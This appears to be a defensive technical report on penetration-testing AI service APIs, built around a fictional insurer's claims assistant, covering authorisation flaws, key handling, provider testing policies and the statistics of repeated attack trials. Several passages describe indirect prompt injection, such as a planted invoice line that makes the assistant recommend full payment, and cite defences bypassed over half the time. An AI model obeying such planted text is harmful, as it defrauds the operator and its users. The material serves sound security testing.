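# Penetration testing of AI service APIs: authorisation flaws, key management and model-level abuse

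## What an AI service API is and what a penetration test of one covers

An AI service API (application programming interface) lets programs send requests to a hosted AI model and receive its output. Most organisations that use large models reach them this way. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that this is because few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineering skill needed to train and run a model. They call this hosted arrangement Model-as-a-Service. The company that hosts the model is the provider, and a company that builds a product on it is the developer.

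A penetration test is a time-limited attempt to break a system's security, made with the owner's permission. Testers act as an attacker would and report the weaknesses they find, so that the owner can fix them before a real attacker uses them. In an AI service API, those weaknesses may be in ordinary web software, in the handling of secret keys, or in a language model that reads text from many sources and acts on some of it.

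This report uses a fictional insurer as its example throughout. The insurer runs a claims assistant for two client companies, a car-hire firm and a haulage firm. Each is a tenant, one of several customer organisations that share the same service. Each tenant has an ordinary user, who handles claims, and an administrator. The assistant has five endpoints, addresses that each accept one kind of request: chat, files, document search, fine-tuning (further training of the model on a tenant's own examples) and key administration. Ordinary users may call the first three and administrators all five, but only for their own company. The insurer rents the model from an outside provider.

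The assistant can also look up claim records and queue a payment, which a human handler then approves or rejects. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation on the outcome of an insurance claim before anyone acts on it. The policy waives that review, where the law permits, if the decision is wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying a claim. Because a fraudster would want a claim paid, the fictional insurer still has its handler review payments.

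### One request, from client to model and back

Suppose the car-hire firm's claims handler asks whether the insurer has paid a windscreen claim from March. The firm's software sends the question to the chat endpoint with an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it call an API, usually at the key owner's expense. The request arrives at the insurer's gateway, which is software between callers and one or more model providers that checks keys, applies limits and forwards requests.

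A request needs both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which determines what that caller may read, change or run. An API key is a rather weak form of authentication because it proves only that the caller has the string.

LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the documentation of a gateway that companies can run themselves, describes a typical order of checks. The gateway looks for the key in a cache, then in a database if the cache doesn't have it, and confirms that the key is valid and within its budget. It then applies separate limits on requests and tokens per minute to the key, the user, the team and the whole server. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually bill by the token.) A router picks one of several interchangeable deployments of the model, tries another if the call fails, and can fall back to a different group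 of models. The gateway records spending in a background task after it returns the answer, so the next budget check may use a slightly outdated total. The insurer's own application still has to decide whether this particular handler may see the windscreen claim, because none of these checks does.

The application next assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and adds the handler's question and any earlier conversation. It then performs retrieval, which means fetching stored documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Here the documents are the claim form, a garage invoice and perhaps a letter, so people outside both the insurer and the car-hire firm have written part of the prompt. In other products the application assembles the prompt before sending it to the gateway,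 so a tester needs to know which order applies.

The insurer's system sends the prompt to the provider with a second API key, which the insurer pays for. The provider's interface authenticates the insurer, applies its own rate limits and content rules, and meters the tokens. Behind this interface, an inference server runs the model. According to Zhou and colleagues, this server processes requests from different customers in the same batches, keeps intermediate results in memory, and reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. This sharing makes the service cheaper, but it also lets one customer's requests affect how quickly another customer gets an answer.

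The model's output may be a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to run a function. Here it is a tool call for the claim record. The application fetches the record, adds it to the prompt and calls the model again, so a single question can produce several billed requests. How much damage a wrong tool call could do depends on the permissions the application uses when it runs the call. The second response contains the answer, and the handler reads that the insurer paid the claim.

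### Layers, boundaries and who controls them

Zhou and colleagues divide such a service into five layers, numbered from the provider's assets towards the user. A request passes through them in a different order. The windscreen question entered at an interface (L3), went through prompt assembly (L4) and then the provider's own interface to the inference server (L2), and came back as output (L5). Who controls each layer depends on how the customer buys the model.

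| Layer | Public API | Private deployment | Resold service |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: training data, model weights, customer adaptations | Provider | Provider supplies the weights; the customer controls or audits where they run | Upstream provider, on the reseller's word |
| L2: inference server | Provider | Customer, or provider under the customer's audit | Upstream provider or reseller; the customer cannot verify which |
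| L3: interface and metering | Provider | Customer, or provider under the customer's audit | Reseller, in front of any upstream interface |
| L4: prompt assembly | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| L5: answers, tool actions, later use of the text | Developer and end users | Developer and end users | Developer and end users |

The boundaries between some of these cells are less clear in real contracts. The insurer uses a public API but also runs its own gateway, which is in effect a second L3 in front of the provider's.

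The same paper marks five trust boundaries, places where parties with no particular reason to trust each other exchange something. TB1 lies between the client and the interface. Prompts go in, and the output includes text, response times and, on some services, the probabilities the model assigned to each token. TB2 separates tenants whose requests share an inference server. TB4 lies between the customer and the provider or reseller. The customer sends data and receives an answer, along with a claim about which model produced it and how many tokens it used. TB5 separates the provider from its suppliers of training data, model files and software libraries.

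TB3 differs from the others because it runs through the middle of the prompt. The developer's instructions should outrank the user's question, and both should outrank text from a retrieved document. But the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in current models enforces this ranking. This makes prompt injection possible, where text makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. In direct injection, the user types the text. In indirect injection, someone plants it in a web page, file or tool result that the application later adds to the prompt.

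The scheme leaves a gap for penetration testers. TB2 concerns the shared inference server, but the insurer's most obvious tenant problem would be a document search that returns the haulage firm's files to the car-hire firm. That failure happens in the insurer's own code and database, so it could occur even if the provider's server were perfectly isolated. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) takes a wider view that suits penetration testing better. It defines a system built on a language model as the model together with software components such as user interfaces, APIs and databases, and it counts the weaknesses of every component. One of its examples is a fault in open-source software that ChatGPT depended on, which exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

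### Three classes of threat

An authorisation flaw lets an identified caller do something the owner never meant to allow. For example, when the car-hire firm's handler asks for a file, the file endpoint confirms that the key is valid but doesn't check which company owns the file, so the handler receives a haulage company's claim.

Poor key management includes anything that lets unauthorised people get a key or leaves a key working for too long. For example, a programmer at the insurer publishes sample code that contains the provider key. A stranger copies the key, and the insurer pays for whatever the stranger runs.

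Model-level abuse exploits how the model or its serving system behaves to cause harm through requests the API accepts as valid. For example, a garage adds a line to its invoice telling any automated reader to recommend payment in full, and the assistant does so. The key was genuine and the handler was authorised to open the invoice, so an access log would show nothing wrong.

### Penetration tests and their neighbours

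The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors, typically working under specific constraints, try to defeat a system's security features. According to one definition in the entry, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness. For the insurer, an ordinary user's leaked key is a limited problem, but it becomes serious if the key administration endpoint also accepts that key and issues new ones.

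A vulnerability scan does much less than a penetration test. Microsoft, in its rules for security testing, defines it as the use of automated tools to detect and report known vulnerabilities. NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* entry similarly defines it as a technique for identifying machines and their associated weaknesses. A scan might well find an outdated library in the insurer's gateway, but it would probably miss the car-hire firm's access to the haulage file, because the rule against that access comes from the insurer's business and isn't in any database of known flaws. The UK government, in its guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, asks public services to do both kinds of testing often while they build.

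AI red teaming is adversarial testing of what people can make a model or AI system say, reveal or do. The boundary between it and penetration testing is unsettled. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community that writes software security standards, first separates the two. It later includes prompt injection in the scope of penetration tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools), alongside gateway controls and exposed credentials. Including prompt injection seems more practical for an API. If an invoice can make the assistant queue a payment, the insurer has a security failure, whether a red team or a penetration tester finds it. A red team may also study things with little bearing on security, such as whether the assistant is rude to claimants.

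A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs a fixed set of tasks, with no adversary involved. The insurer might measure the share of claims that the assistant summarises correctly, but a high score would not show whether the assistant summarises them for the right company. OWASP AI Exchange does list one security use for performance tests, which is detecting whether someone has permanently altered a model's behaviour by tampering with the model or its training data.

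### Why a tester needs two permissions

The insurer can agree to an attack on what it controls: its application, its gateway and its test accounts. It cannot agree on behalf of the provider, whose servers may be handling other customers' requests at the same time. That difference can matter legally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and security professionals have complained for years that its wording could make criminals of them. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government announced in May 2026 that the bill would reform the Act. Campaigners want a statutory defence for legitimate testers, who without one rely on being able to show who consented to what.

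Some providers publish standing permission for penetration tests. Since June 2017, customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, have not needed advance approval to test their own resources. Microsoft encourages attempts to break out of AI system boundaries, including the restrictions in a system prompt, as long as testers stay inside their own tenant. It forbids access to other customers' data, denial-of-service tests, and the use of any credential that is not the tester's own, even one that has leaked publicly. An outside firm also needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, which Microsoft does not grant on the customer's behalf.

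Other providers are stricter, especially about testing the model itself. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its products' guardrails without prior authorisation, whether by jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) or by prompt injection. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud company or a reseller. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, but do not define "unsolicited". Permission to test the surrounding software may not cover the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers technical flaws such as privilege escalation but excludes adversarial testing of models. Cloud companies also set different rules for different products. According to its *Vulnerability Reporting* page, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers run penetration tests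 without approval only on listed services, and it does not support any customer testing of Connect Customer, which is unlisted.

When one company hosts another's model, the tester may need to comply with both companies' policies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, if AWS retains inputs and outputs, it does not share them with the outside companies whose models it hosts. A model's maker might therefore never see the test traffic, but its usage policy would still apply.

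It is unclear how far these policies reach. If a tester puts a harmless instruction in a made-up invoice to see whether the insurer's assistant obeys it, the wording could be read as treating this as an attack on the provider's guardrails or only on the insurer's. It is much safer to ask the provider beforehand. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access when it suspects a violation, which could stop the insurer's claims assistant from working during business hours. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt even a valid test.

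The insurer's testers should have two documents before they start. One comes from the provider and covers the model and the hosting. It can be either published rules or a specific approval. The other comes from the insurer and names the five endpoints, the four test accounts and the dates, and sets a spending limit. It should also require the testers to stop at once if they disrupt the service, a term that *Vulnerability and penetration testing* recommends for any outside firm.

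## How testing a model API differs from testing an ordinary API

Much of the insurer's test resembles a test of an ordinary web API. The testers still try to insert database commands into request fields and look for debugging pages left open to the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, publishes tables that match security controls for AI products to the threats they reduce. The tables list ordinary API flaws beside threats specific to models, and one control often addresses both. For example, restricting a model's interface to authorised users helps protect against callers who read other people's records and people who try to steal the model.

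Broken access control is the easiest of these flaws to plan tests for. Four test accounts and five endpoints make twenty combinations. The gateway should allow sixteen and refuse four, because the two ordinary users are not allowed to call the fine-tuning or key administration endpoints. The tester then uses each account to request the other company's files, and the insurer's software should refuse every time. One request is normally enough for each check. If the car-hire firm's ordinary user requests a new key and gets one, the control is broken.

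OpenAI makes the same distinction when it sorts incoming reports. According to *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), the program rewards reports of AI-specific abuse, such as prompt injection, but reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to the company's older security bounty.

### What changes when a model answers

The file endpoint should return either the file or a refusal, and a script can tell which. The chat endpoint has no fixed correct output. It may word its answer differently each time, and several of those answers may be acceptable. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026) argues that test suites built for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, fail when testers apply them to AI.

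A person or a program therefore has to judge each answer, and either can make mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on penetration testing with language models, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks against one endpoint. When the researchers read the answers, they found that most were refusals, which the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless answers.

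With those two figures, most of the scorer's flags are false when real successes are rare. In 1,000 tries with a 2% success rate, the scorer flags 18 of the 20 successes and 294 of the 980 harmless answers, so fewer than 6% of its 312 flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ), where π is the share of tries that really succeed, η is the chance of flagging a success and φ is the chance of flagging a harmless answer.

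Checking for an attack's effect is often easier than judging the wording of the model's answer. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method, and checking for triggered actions where the application acts on the model's output. One of its simple examples treats any series of digits as a leaked phone number. In a claims assistant, that test would raise false alarms on most answers, because they contain a claim number. The insurer's testers could instead plant an invented phone number in a haulage file and search the answers for that number only.

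**Instructions and data in one channel.** Programmers can prevent database injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep the garage's invoice apart from the developer's instructions. Developers can train the model to rank its instructions, or put a filter in front of it, but both defences rely on a model recognising the attack.

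Such defences have a poor record. Zhou and colleagues describe one team that got past all eight defences against indirect injection that it tested, with success rates above 50% against each. Another team got past all twelve defences it tried, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. A tester who fails to inject a prompt therefore has evidence only about how often such attacks succeed, and can't rule out the whole class of attack. The tests also need to cover every route by which text reaches the model, with the production filters switched on.

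A limit on requests per minute roughly limits cost on an ordinary API, but on a model API cost depends on the number of tokens used. A question about a windscreen might use 2,000 tokens and one about a 300-page medical report 200,000, yet a request counter records each as one request. The counter also misses hidden tokens. According to Zhou and colleagues, when a model reasons before it answers, the customer is often billed for more than ten times as many hidden tokens as the answer contains. RAND lists limits on requests and on resource consumption as separate controls, and the insurer's testers should try to exceed both.

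The testing costs money too. A series of 150 tries, each with three model calls of 6,000 tokens, uses 2.7 million tokens, so the spending limit in the insurer's authorisation letter limits how rare a failure the testers can hope to find.

Zhou and colleagues note that batching and hardware introduce small numerical differences into a model's output. These can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model selects, so its answers may vary even after the tester turns off its deliberate randomness. Caching can have the opposite effect, because some services store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions. If the insurer's gateway did this, fifty identical tries might produce one answer from the model and forty-nine copies. The testers should bypass that cache for repeated runs and test it separately, because a shared cache can also leak information between tenants.

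The provider can update the model or its filters without notice, so the insurer's assistant can behave differently even when nobody at the insurer has touched it. Configurations of the same underlying model can also behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, released with different levels of safeguards, so a finding against one may not hold for the other.

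OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, recommends logging the model version with each request and tracking changes to prompts and safeguards. That helps only with changes the insurer knows about. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers of a model with secret weights can check for drift only by comparing new answers with their own earlier samples. So the insurer's testers might run a fixed set of 100 prompts on the first day, save the answers, and run the same set on the last day. If the assistant refused 92 at first and only 70 at the end, the early and late findings probably describe different systems.

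### Two test plans from OWASP

The OWASP AI Exchange divides testing into layers so that testers can state which parts of a system they covered. It has a four-layer scheme for agents and a five-layer scheme for systems that use retrieval. The insurer's assistant is an agent that uses retrieval, so its testers need both schemes.

| Scheme | Layer | An example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model reasoning | Can text in an invoice change what the assistant is trying to do? |
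| Agent | Tool execution | Does the payment function reject a claim number from the other tenant? |
| Agent | Infrastructure | Do the gateway's limits hold, and can the assistant alter its own logs? |
| Agent | Communication between agents | Nothing yet, as the insurer runs only one agent |
| Retrieval | Ingestion | Can a malformed PDF crash or take over the software that reads it? |
| Retrieval | Indexing | Does a deleted claim file also disappear from the search index? |
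| Retrieval | Retrieval | Does a search by one tenant ever return the other's documents? |
| Retrieval | Prompt assembly | Does the prompt mark a garage's letter as data? |
| Retrieval | Output | Does a link in an invoice become a live link on the handler's screen? |

The AI Testing Guide is a separate project, which OWASP still classes as an incubator project. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. OWASP divides the guide's 32 named tests into four parts:

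- Application (14 tests), including direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, and disclosure of the system prompt.
- Model (7 tests), including poisoned training sets and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Infrastructure (6 tests), including resource exhaustion, tampering in the supply chain, and plug-ins that exceed their boundaries.
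- Data (5 tests), including exposure of training data and the removal of data while the system is running.

According to Practical DevSecOps, a training company, this division closely follows Google's Secure AI Framework.

The guide goes beyond security to include tests for toxic output, biased content and hallucination (confident but false statements), which many penetration tests would leave out. But none of the 32 titles mentions authorisation, tenants or API keys. A team that used the titles as its whole checklist could test the assistant for weeks without finding out whether the file endpoint checks who owns a file. The AI Exchange's layers include credentials, key management and isolation between tenants, so they make a better outline for the insurer's test. The guide can then supply the model-related checks.

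The AI Exchange also recommends setting minimum coverage in advance and reporting anything left untested as a finding. This matters more for a model API than for an ordinary one, where a list of endpoints gives a fair idea of how much there is to test. The insurer's chat endpoint is one address, but text can reach the model behind it from claim forms, invoices, letters and tool results.

### Testing access controls without the model

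Suppose the insurer's only protection between tenants is a system prompt instruction never to show one company's files to the other. The testers log in as the car-hire firm's handler and ask for a haulage claim twenty times. The assistant declines each time. The insurer might take this as proof that the control works.

The AI Exchange's method would catch the mistake, because testers send their own tool calls to the access-control layer or the gateway without going through the model. They likewise query the search index directly, using each tenant's credentials. If the index returns a haulage document to the car-hire firm, the system fails the test even if the model would have declined to use the document, because the data has already crossed the boundary between the two companies.

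A direct test also gives a much clearer result. If the model failed to follow its instruction 2% of the time, a tester who sent twenty requests through the chat endpoint would have a 67% chance of seeing only refusals. A direct call would expose the missing check at once. It would also show where the fault lies, whereas a leak through the chat endpoint could come from the index, the application or the model.

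The AI Exchange states that controls which exist only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection". Enforcement means that code outside the model checks the caller's identity and refuses unauthorised requests, whatever text the model has produced. An instruction in the system prompt is only part of the text that influences the model's output. Training can make the model favour that instruction, which usefully lowers the failure rate. But an attacker can keep rewording the injected text to get past the instruction, whereas rewording it would not change the result of code that compares two company names.

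Direct tests can't replace tests through the model. The car-hire firm's handler is allowed to request payments on the firm's own claims, so a payment triggered by a planted invoice may pass every access check. The AI Exchange recommends first confirming that each control works under normal conditions, because otherwise testers can't tell whether an attack defeated it or it never worked.

### How many tries a test needs

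Say that a line planted in a garage's invoice makes the assistant recommend full payment in a fraction p of tries. Assume for now that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of failure whatever happened in the others. One try passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so all n tries pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

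1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 2% chance of exposing the problem, even a competent team has about a 36% chance, (0.98)^50, of missing it in 50 tries. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the team needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) tries, which is about 148.3, so 149.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 50 tries | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
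| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a perfect scorer. If the scorer catches only 90% of failures, a 2% failure rate appears as 1.8%, and the testers need 165 tries.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. If 100 tries produce no failures, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives 2.95%, the highest true rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tries, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives about the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to a widely used set of 520 attack prompts and finds that a clean run still allows a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

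A rate near 3% would mean about 300 failures a day on a service that handles 10,000 requests a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. It also assumes that all the requests resemble the ones in the test. If only one in a hundred involved a doctored invoice, the limit for that attack would be about three failures a day.

Kaur points out that a clean result on one mixture of prompts sets no limit on failures in a different mixture, unless there is some reason to link the two. She compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. She notes that this shows only that the attack prompts differ from ordinary use, because real attacks may also look quite different from ordinary queries. The insurer therefore has reason to plant test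 instructions in realistic invoices and letters, and to include documents that rank low in a search as well as those that come first.

### Why an attacker breaks the formula

A fraudster reads each refusal, changes the wording and tries again, so his attempts aren't independent and his chance of success may rise as he goes. If it started at 2% and gained one percentage point with each attempt, he would have a 92% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts. The formula, with p fixed at 2%, would give 33%.

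The AI Exchange warns that a safety rule that holds on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth, and it tells testers to test single questions and conversations separately. Good results on one don't predict good results on the other.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial and can't claim the 3% limit that a hundred independent trials would give. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without seeing the first expert's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by miscounting trials.

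One failed campaign can still be good evidence that a system is acceptable, if the method separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones well. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would cut those odds by only a third. A high success rate alone is therefore little help in judging a method.

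Measuring the first of those rates requires a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. The insurer could build one by switching off the protections in a copy of its assistant. If the testers can't break even that copy, their failure to break the real one is very weak evidence that it is secure. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

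A test can also be less thorough than it looks if its tries depend on each other. Testers often write a few basic attacks and then paraphrase them, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of paraphrases in each family and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With ten families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 100 tries count as about 53 independent ones. If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is then about 5.5% rather than 3%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for the final report.

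A single average success rate can be misleading. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached that level. The most likely explanation is that the average combines easy targets with others against which attacks almost never succeeded. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. The insurer should therefore ask for a separate rate for each endpoint and each route into the prompt.

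Using an AI agent to carry out the attacks adds another source of variation, because the agent may take a different path on each run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of an attacking model and a target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences between attackers.

### Reporting a failure that comes and goes

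A developer who follows the steps in an ordinary finding sees the fault, but one who tries the doctored invoice only once will probably see nothing and may close the report. The AI Exchange therefore asks for both the steps and the reproduction rate, which is the share of repeated attempts in which the finding occurs.

The rate should come with its raw numbers. If the assistant recommended payment in 3 of 50 tries, "6%" sounds more precise than it is, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The report should also define a try. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would have seen one. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures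 by AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

A developer also needs to know what the testers tested. *Input threats* recommends recording the input, model version and settings together with the output, because a record of the output alone proves little when the same input can produce different outputs. For the insurer, the record would include the date, the text of the invoice, the version of the system prompt, the filters in force and whether any cache was on. It should also include the scoring method and the number of flagged answers that a person checked.

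Some bounty programmes set a minimum rate at which a reported failure must occur. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time. That makes sense for a company that has to sort through reports from strangers, since a failure that occurs half the time has about a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five tries. It would be a bad rule for the insurer's penetration test, because the insurer has already paid for the tries, and a failure that moves money belongs in the report even if it occurs only 2% of the time.

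### Rating severity

The AI Exchange bases its rating on the harm a successful attack would do and the likelihood that someone will attempt it. It tells testers to assume attackers know the attack, so the likelihood of indirect injection depends on whether an outsider can get text into the model's input. Any garage can send the insurer an invoice, so that likelihood is high.

The reproduction rate indicates how many attempts an attacker needs. If a doctored invoice works once in 200 tries, a fraudster who submits 200 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success, and software can produce the invoices in minutes. A rate limit or an alert may slow the fraudster enough to matter. *Input threats* calculates that an attack needing 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one per minute. Testers should try the limit and the alert before lowering a rating because of either.

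Rare failures can matter a great deal even without an attacker. Suppose the assistant misstates a date in 20% of its answers, and each mistake costs the insurer £2 of a handler's time, an average of 40p per answer. Suppose it also reveals another tenant's medical file in one answer in 2,000, and each leak costs £50,000 in compensation and legal fees. That averages £25 per answer, more than sixty times as much. The AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers seldom saw it. It also rates findings on agents more severely when the action is irreversible, when the effect persists into later sessions, when it can spread to other agents or when the agent acts without supervision. A queued payment that a handler must approve scores lower than an automatic one, provided the handler reads what he approves. The AI Exchange suggests testing that too, for instance by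 checking whether urgent wording or a long queue leads people to approve without reading.

Severity also affects how much testing is enough. Kaur considers an evaluator who thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. To justify release, a clean result must shift those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, the evaluator needs 915 tries without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, the evaluator needs 9,204, and few penetration tests could include that many. For failures that rare and that serious, the insurer would do better to put a check in code and test the code directly.

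### Retesting after a fix

A developer who fixes a file endpoint can show that the fix works with one request, plus a few for similar files and accounts. A fix for the doctored invoice is harder to verify. Suppose the testers saw 4 failures in 200 tries, the developer rewrote the system prompt, and a quick retest of 20 tries found no failures. If the rewrite had no effect and the true failure rate were still 2%, a retest of 20 tries would find no failures 67% of the time, while one of 200 tries would find none less than 2% of the time. A retest therefore needs at least as many tries as the original test.

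A retest sometimes needs more tries than the original test. If the original test found k failures, a retest of the same length has roughly an e^(−k) chance of finding none, even if nothing has changed. That chance is about 37% for one failure, 14% for two and 5% for three. After a single failure, testers should run about three times as many tries in the retest to reduce the chance to about 5%.

A partial fix may also produce a clean retest. Showing that a change has halved a failure rate is much harder than showing that it has removed a common failure. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts before the change and another 3,700 after it. If the insurer can't run that many, the retest report can give the new upper limit on the failure rate, about 1.5% after 200 clean tries, and leave open whether the rate has fallen to zero.

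The retest should use new wordings of the attack as well as the original, since a filter may block only the sentence in the report. The testers should count results for the original and the new wordings separately, because new wordings don't make up for too few repeats of the original. They also need to check that the assistant can still do its ordinary work; the AI Exchange calls this positive testing. An assistant that now refuses to read any invoice containing the word "payment" would pass the security retest but be useless to the handlers.

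The AI Exchange recommends rerunning the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. The insurer should also rerun them whenever its provider announces a new model or filter, or the fixed set of 100 prompts starts to produce noticeably different answers.

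## Authorisation flaws in the API and its gateway

Software that authorises a request may have to check three things: whether the caller may run the operation, run it on this particular object, and see or change every field involved. Programmers can get any one of these checks wrong and the other two right. OWASP (2023) lists the three failures separately in its API Security Top 10, a ranking of common API risks.

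### Object, function and property

Broken object level authorisation is first in the ranking. It lets a caller who may use an operation apply it to an object they are not authorised to access. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Level Authorization?* attributes the flaw to code that checks access to the function but not to the object. For example, the file endpoint gave the haulage claim to the car-hire firm's handler. Older guides call the flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

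In broken function level authorisation, the caller runs an operation reserved for another role. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes APIs that rely on the client software to call only the appropriate operations. The insurer's web page might hide the "create key" button from ordinary users while the endpoint behind it accepts a request from any of them. An administrative operation may also share an address with an ordinary one, with the verb at the start of the web request determining whether the API reads a file or deletes it.

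Broken object property level authorisation lets a caller who may access an object read or change fields in it that should be restricted. *API 03:2023* gives the example of an API that returns a whole database record and relies on the app to hide the sensitive fields, which anyone who calls the API directly can see. Callers can change restricted fields when the API stores every field in a request without checking whether the caller may set it. OWASP listed the read and write flaws as separate risks in 2019 and merged them in 2023 because both come from a missing check on the field.

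To classify a finding, a tester can ask what the caller should have been able to do. If the caller should never have run the operation, the function-level check failed. If the operation was fine but the object wasn't, the object-level check failed, and if only the field was off limits, the property-level check did. In an AI service the same asset can leak or change in all three ways:

| Asset | Object level | Function level | Property level |
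|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | A handler opens the other company's conversation | A handler exports every conversation in the company | A conversation record includes hidden tool results |
| Uploaded file | A handler downloads the other company's medical report | A handler runs the administrators' bulk deletion | A file record includes the uploader's private phone number |
| Fine-tuned model | An administrator uses the other company's model | A handler starts a training job | An administrator edits the field that says who owns the model |
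| System prompt | A tenant reads the prompt that the insurer wrote for the other tenant | A handler calls the developers' editing operation | An ordinary chat response includes the prompt |
| Budget | An administrator reads the other company's spending | A handler resets the company's total | An administrator renames a key and raises its limit in the same request |

Some of these flaws do more damage than their equivalents in an ordinary API. A stranger who uses up a budget costs the insurer money and also stops the claims assistant, because the gateway refuses further calls. A stranger who edits a system prompt changes the answers for everyone who uses that prompt.

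### The insurer's access matrix

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends writing down the intended rules as an authorisation matrix of features against roles, sometimes with data as a third dimension. Developers then test every combination. The twenty combinations of account and endpoint in the insurer's first test plan cover only the function level. A fuller matrix combines five callers (the four test accounts and a caller without credentials), six types of object and four operations (create, read, change and delete), which gives 120 cells.

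Every object in the matrix below belongs to the car-hire firm or exists for its use. The insurer has decided that administrators may do whatever ordinary users in their company may do. It has also kept control of system prompts and budgets, although administrators may view their own company's budget. Each entry covers four cells and shows which operations the API should allow.

| Car-hire firm's object | Car-hire user | Car-hire administrator | Haulage user | Haulage administrator | No credentials |
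|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All four | All four | None | None | None |
| Uploaded file | All four | All four | None | None | None |
| Fine-tuned model | None | All four | None | None | None |
| API key | None | All four | None | None | None |
| Budget | None | Read only | None | None | None |
| System prompt | None | None | None | None | None |

The API should allow 25 of the 120 requests and refuse the other 95. Of the refusals, 48 protect the car-hire firm from the haulage firm, 24 keep out callers without credentials, and 23 limit what the car-hire firm's own staff can do. The testers have to send the 25 permitted requests too, or a server that refused everybody would pass. OWASP's sample test program reports wrong refusals, wrong permissions and any response code that the matrix doesn't predict.

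Budgets have their own row because many gateways store a budget as a field in a key's record. If the matrix had only a single row for keys, it would show that the administrator may change a key, and nobody would test whether the administrator can raise the key's spending limit. Testers using a matrix of objects and operations will find property-level flaws only where sensitive fields have their own rows.

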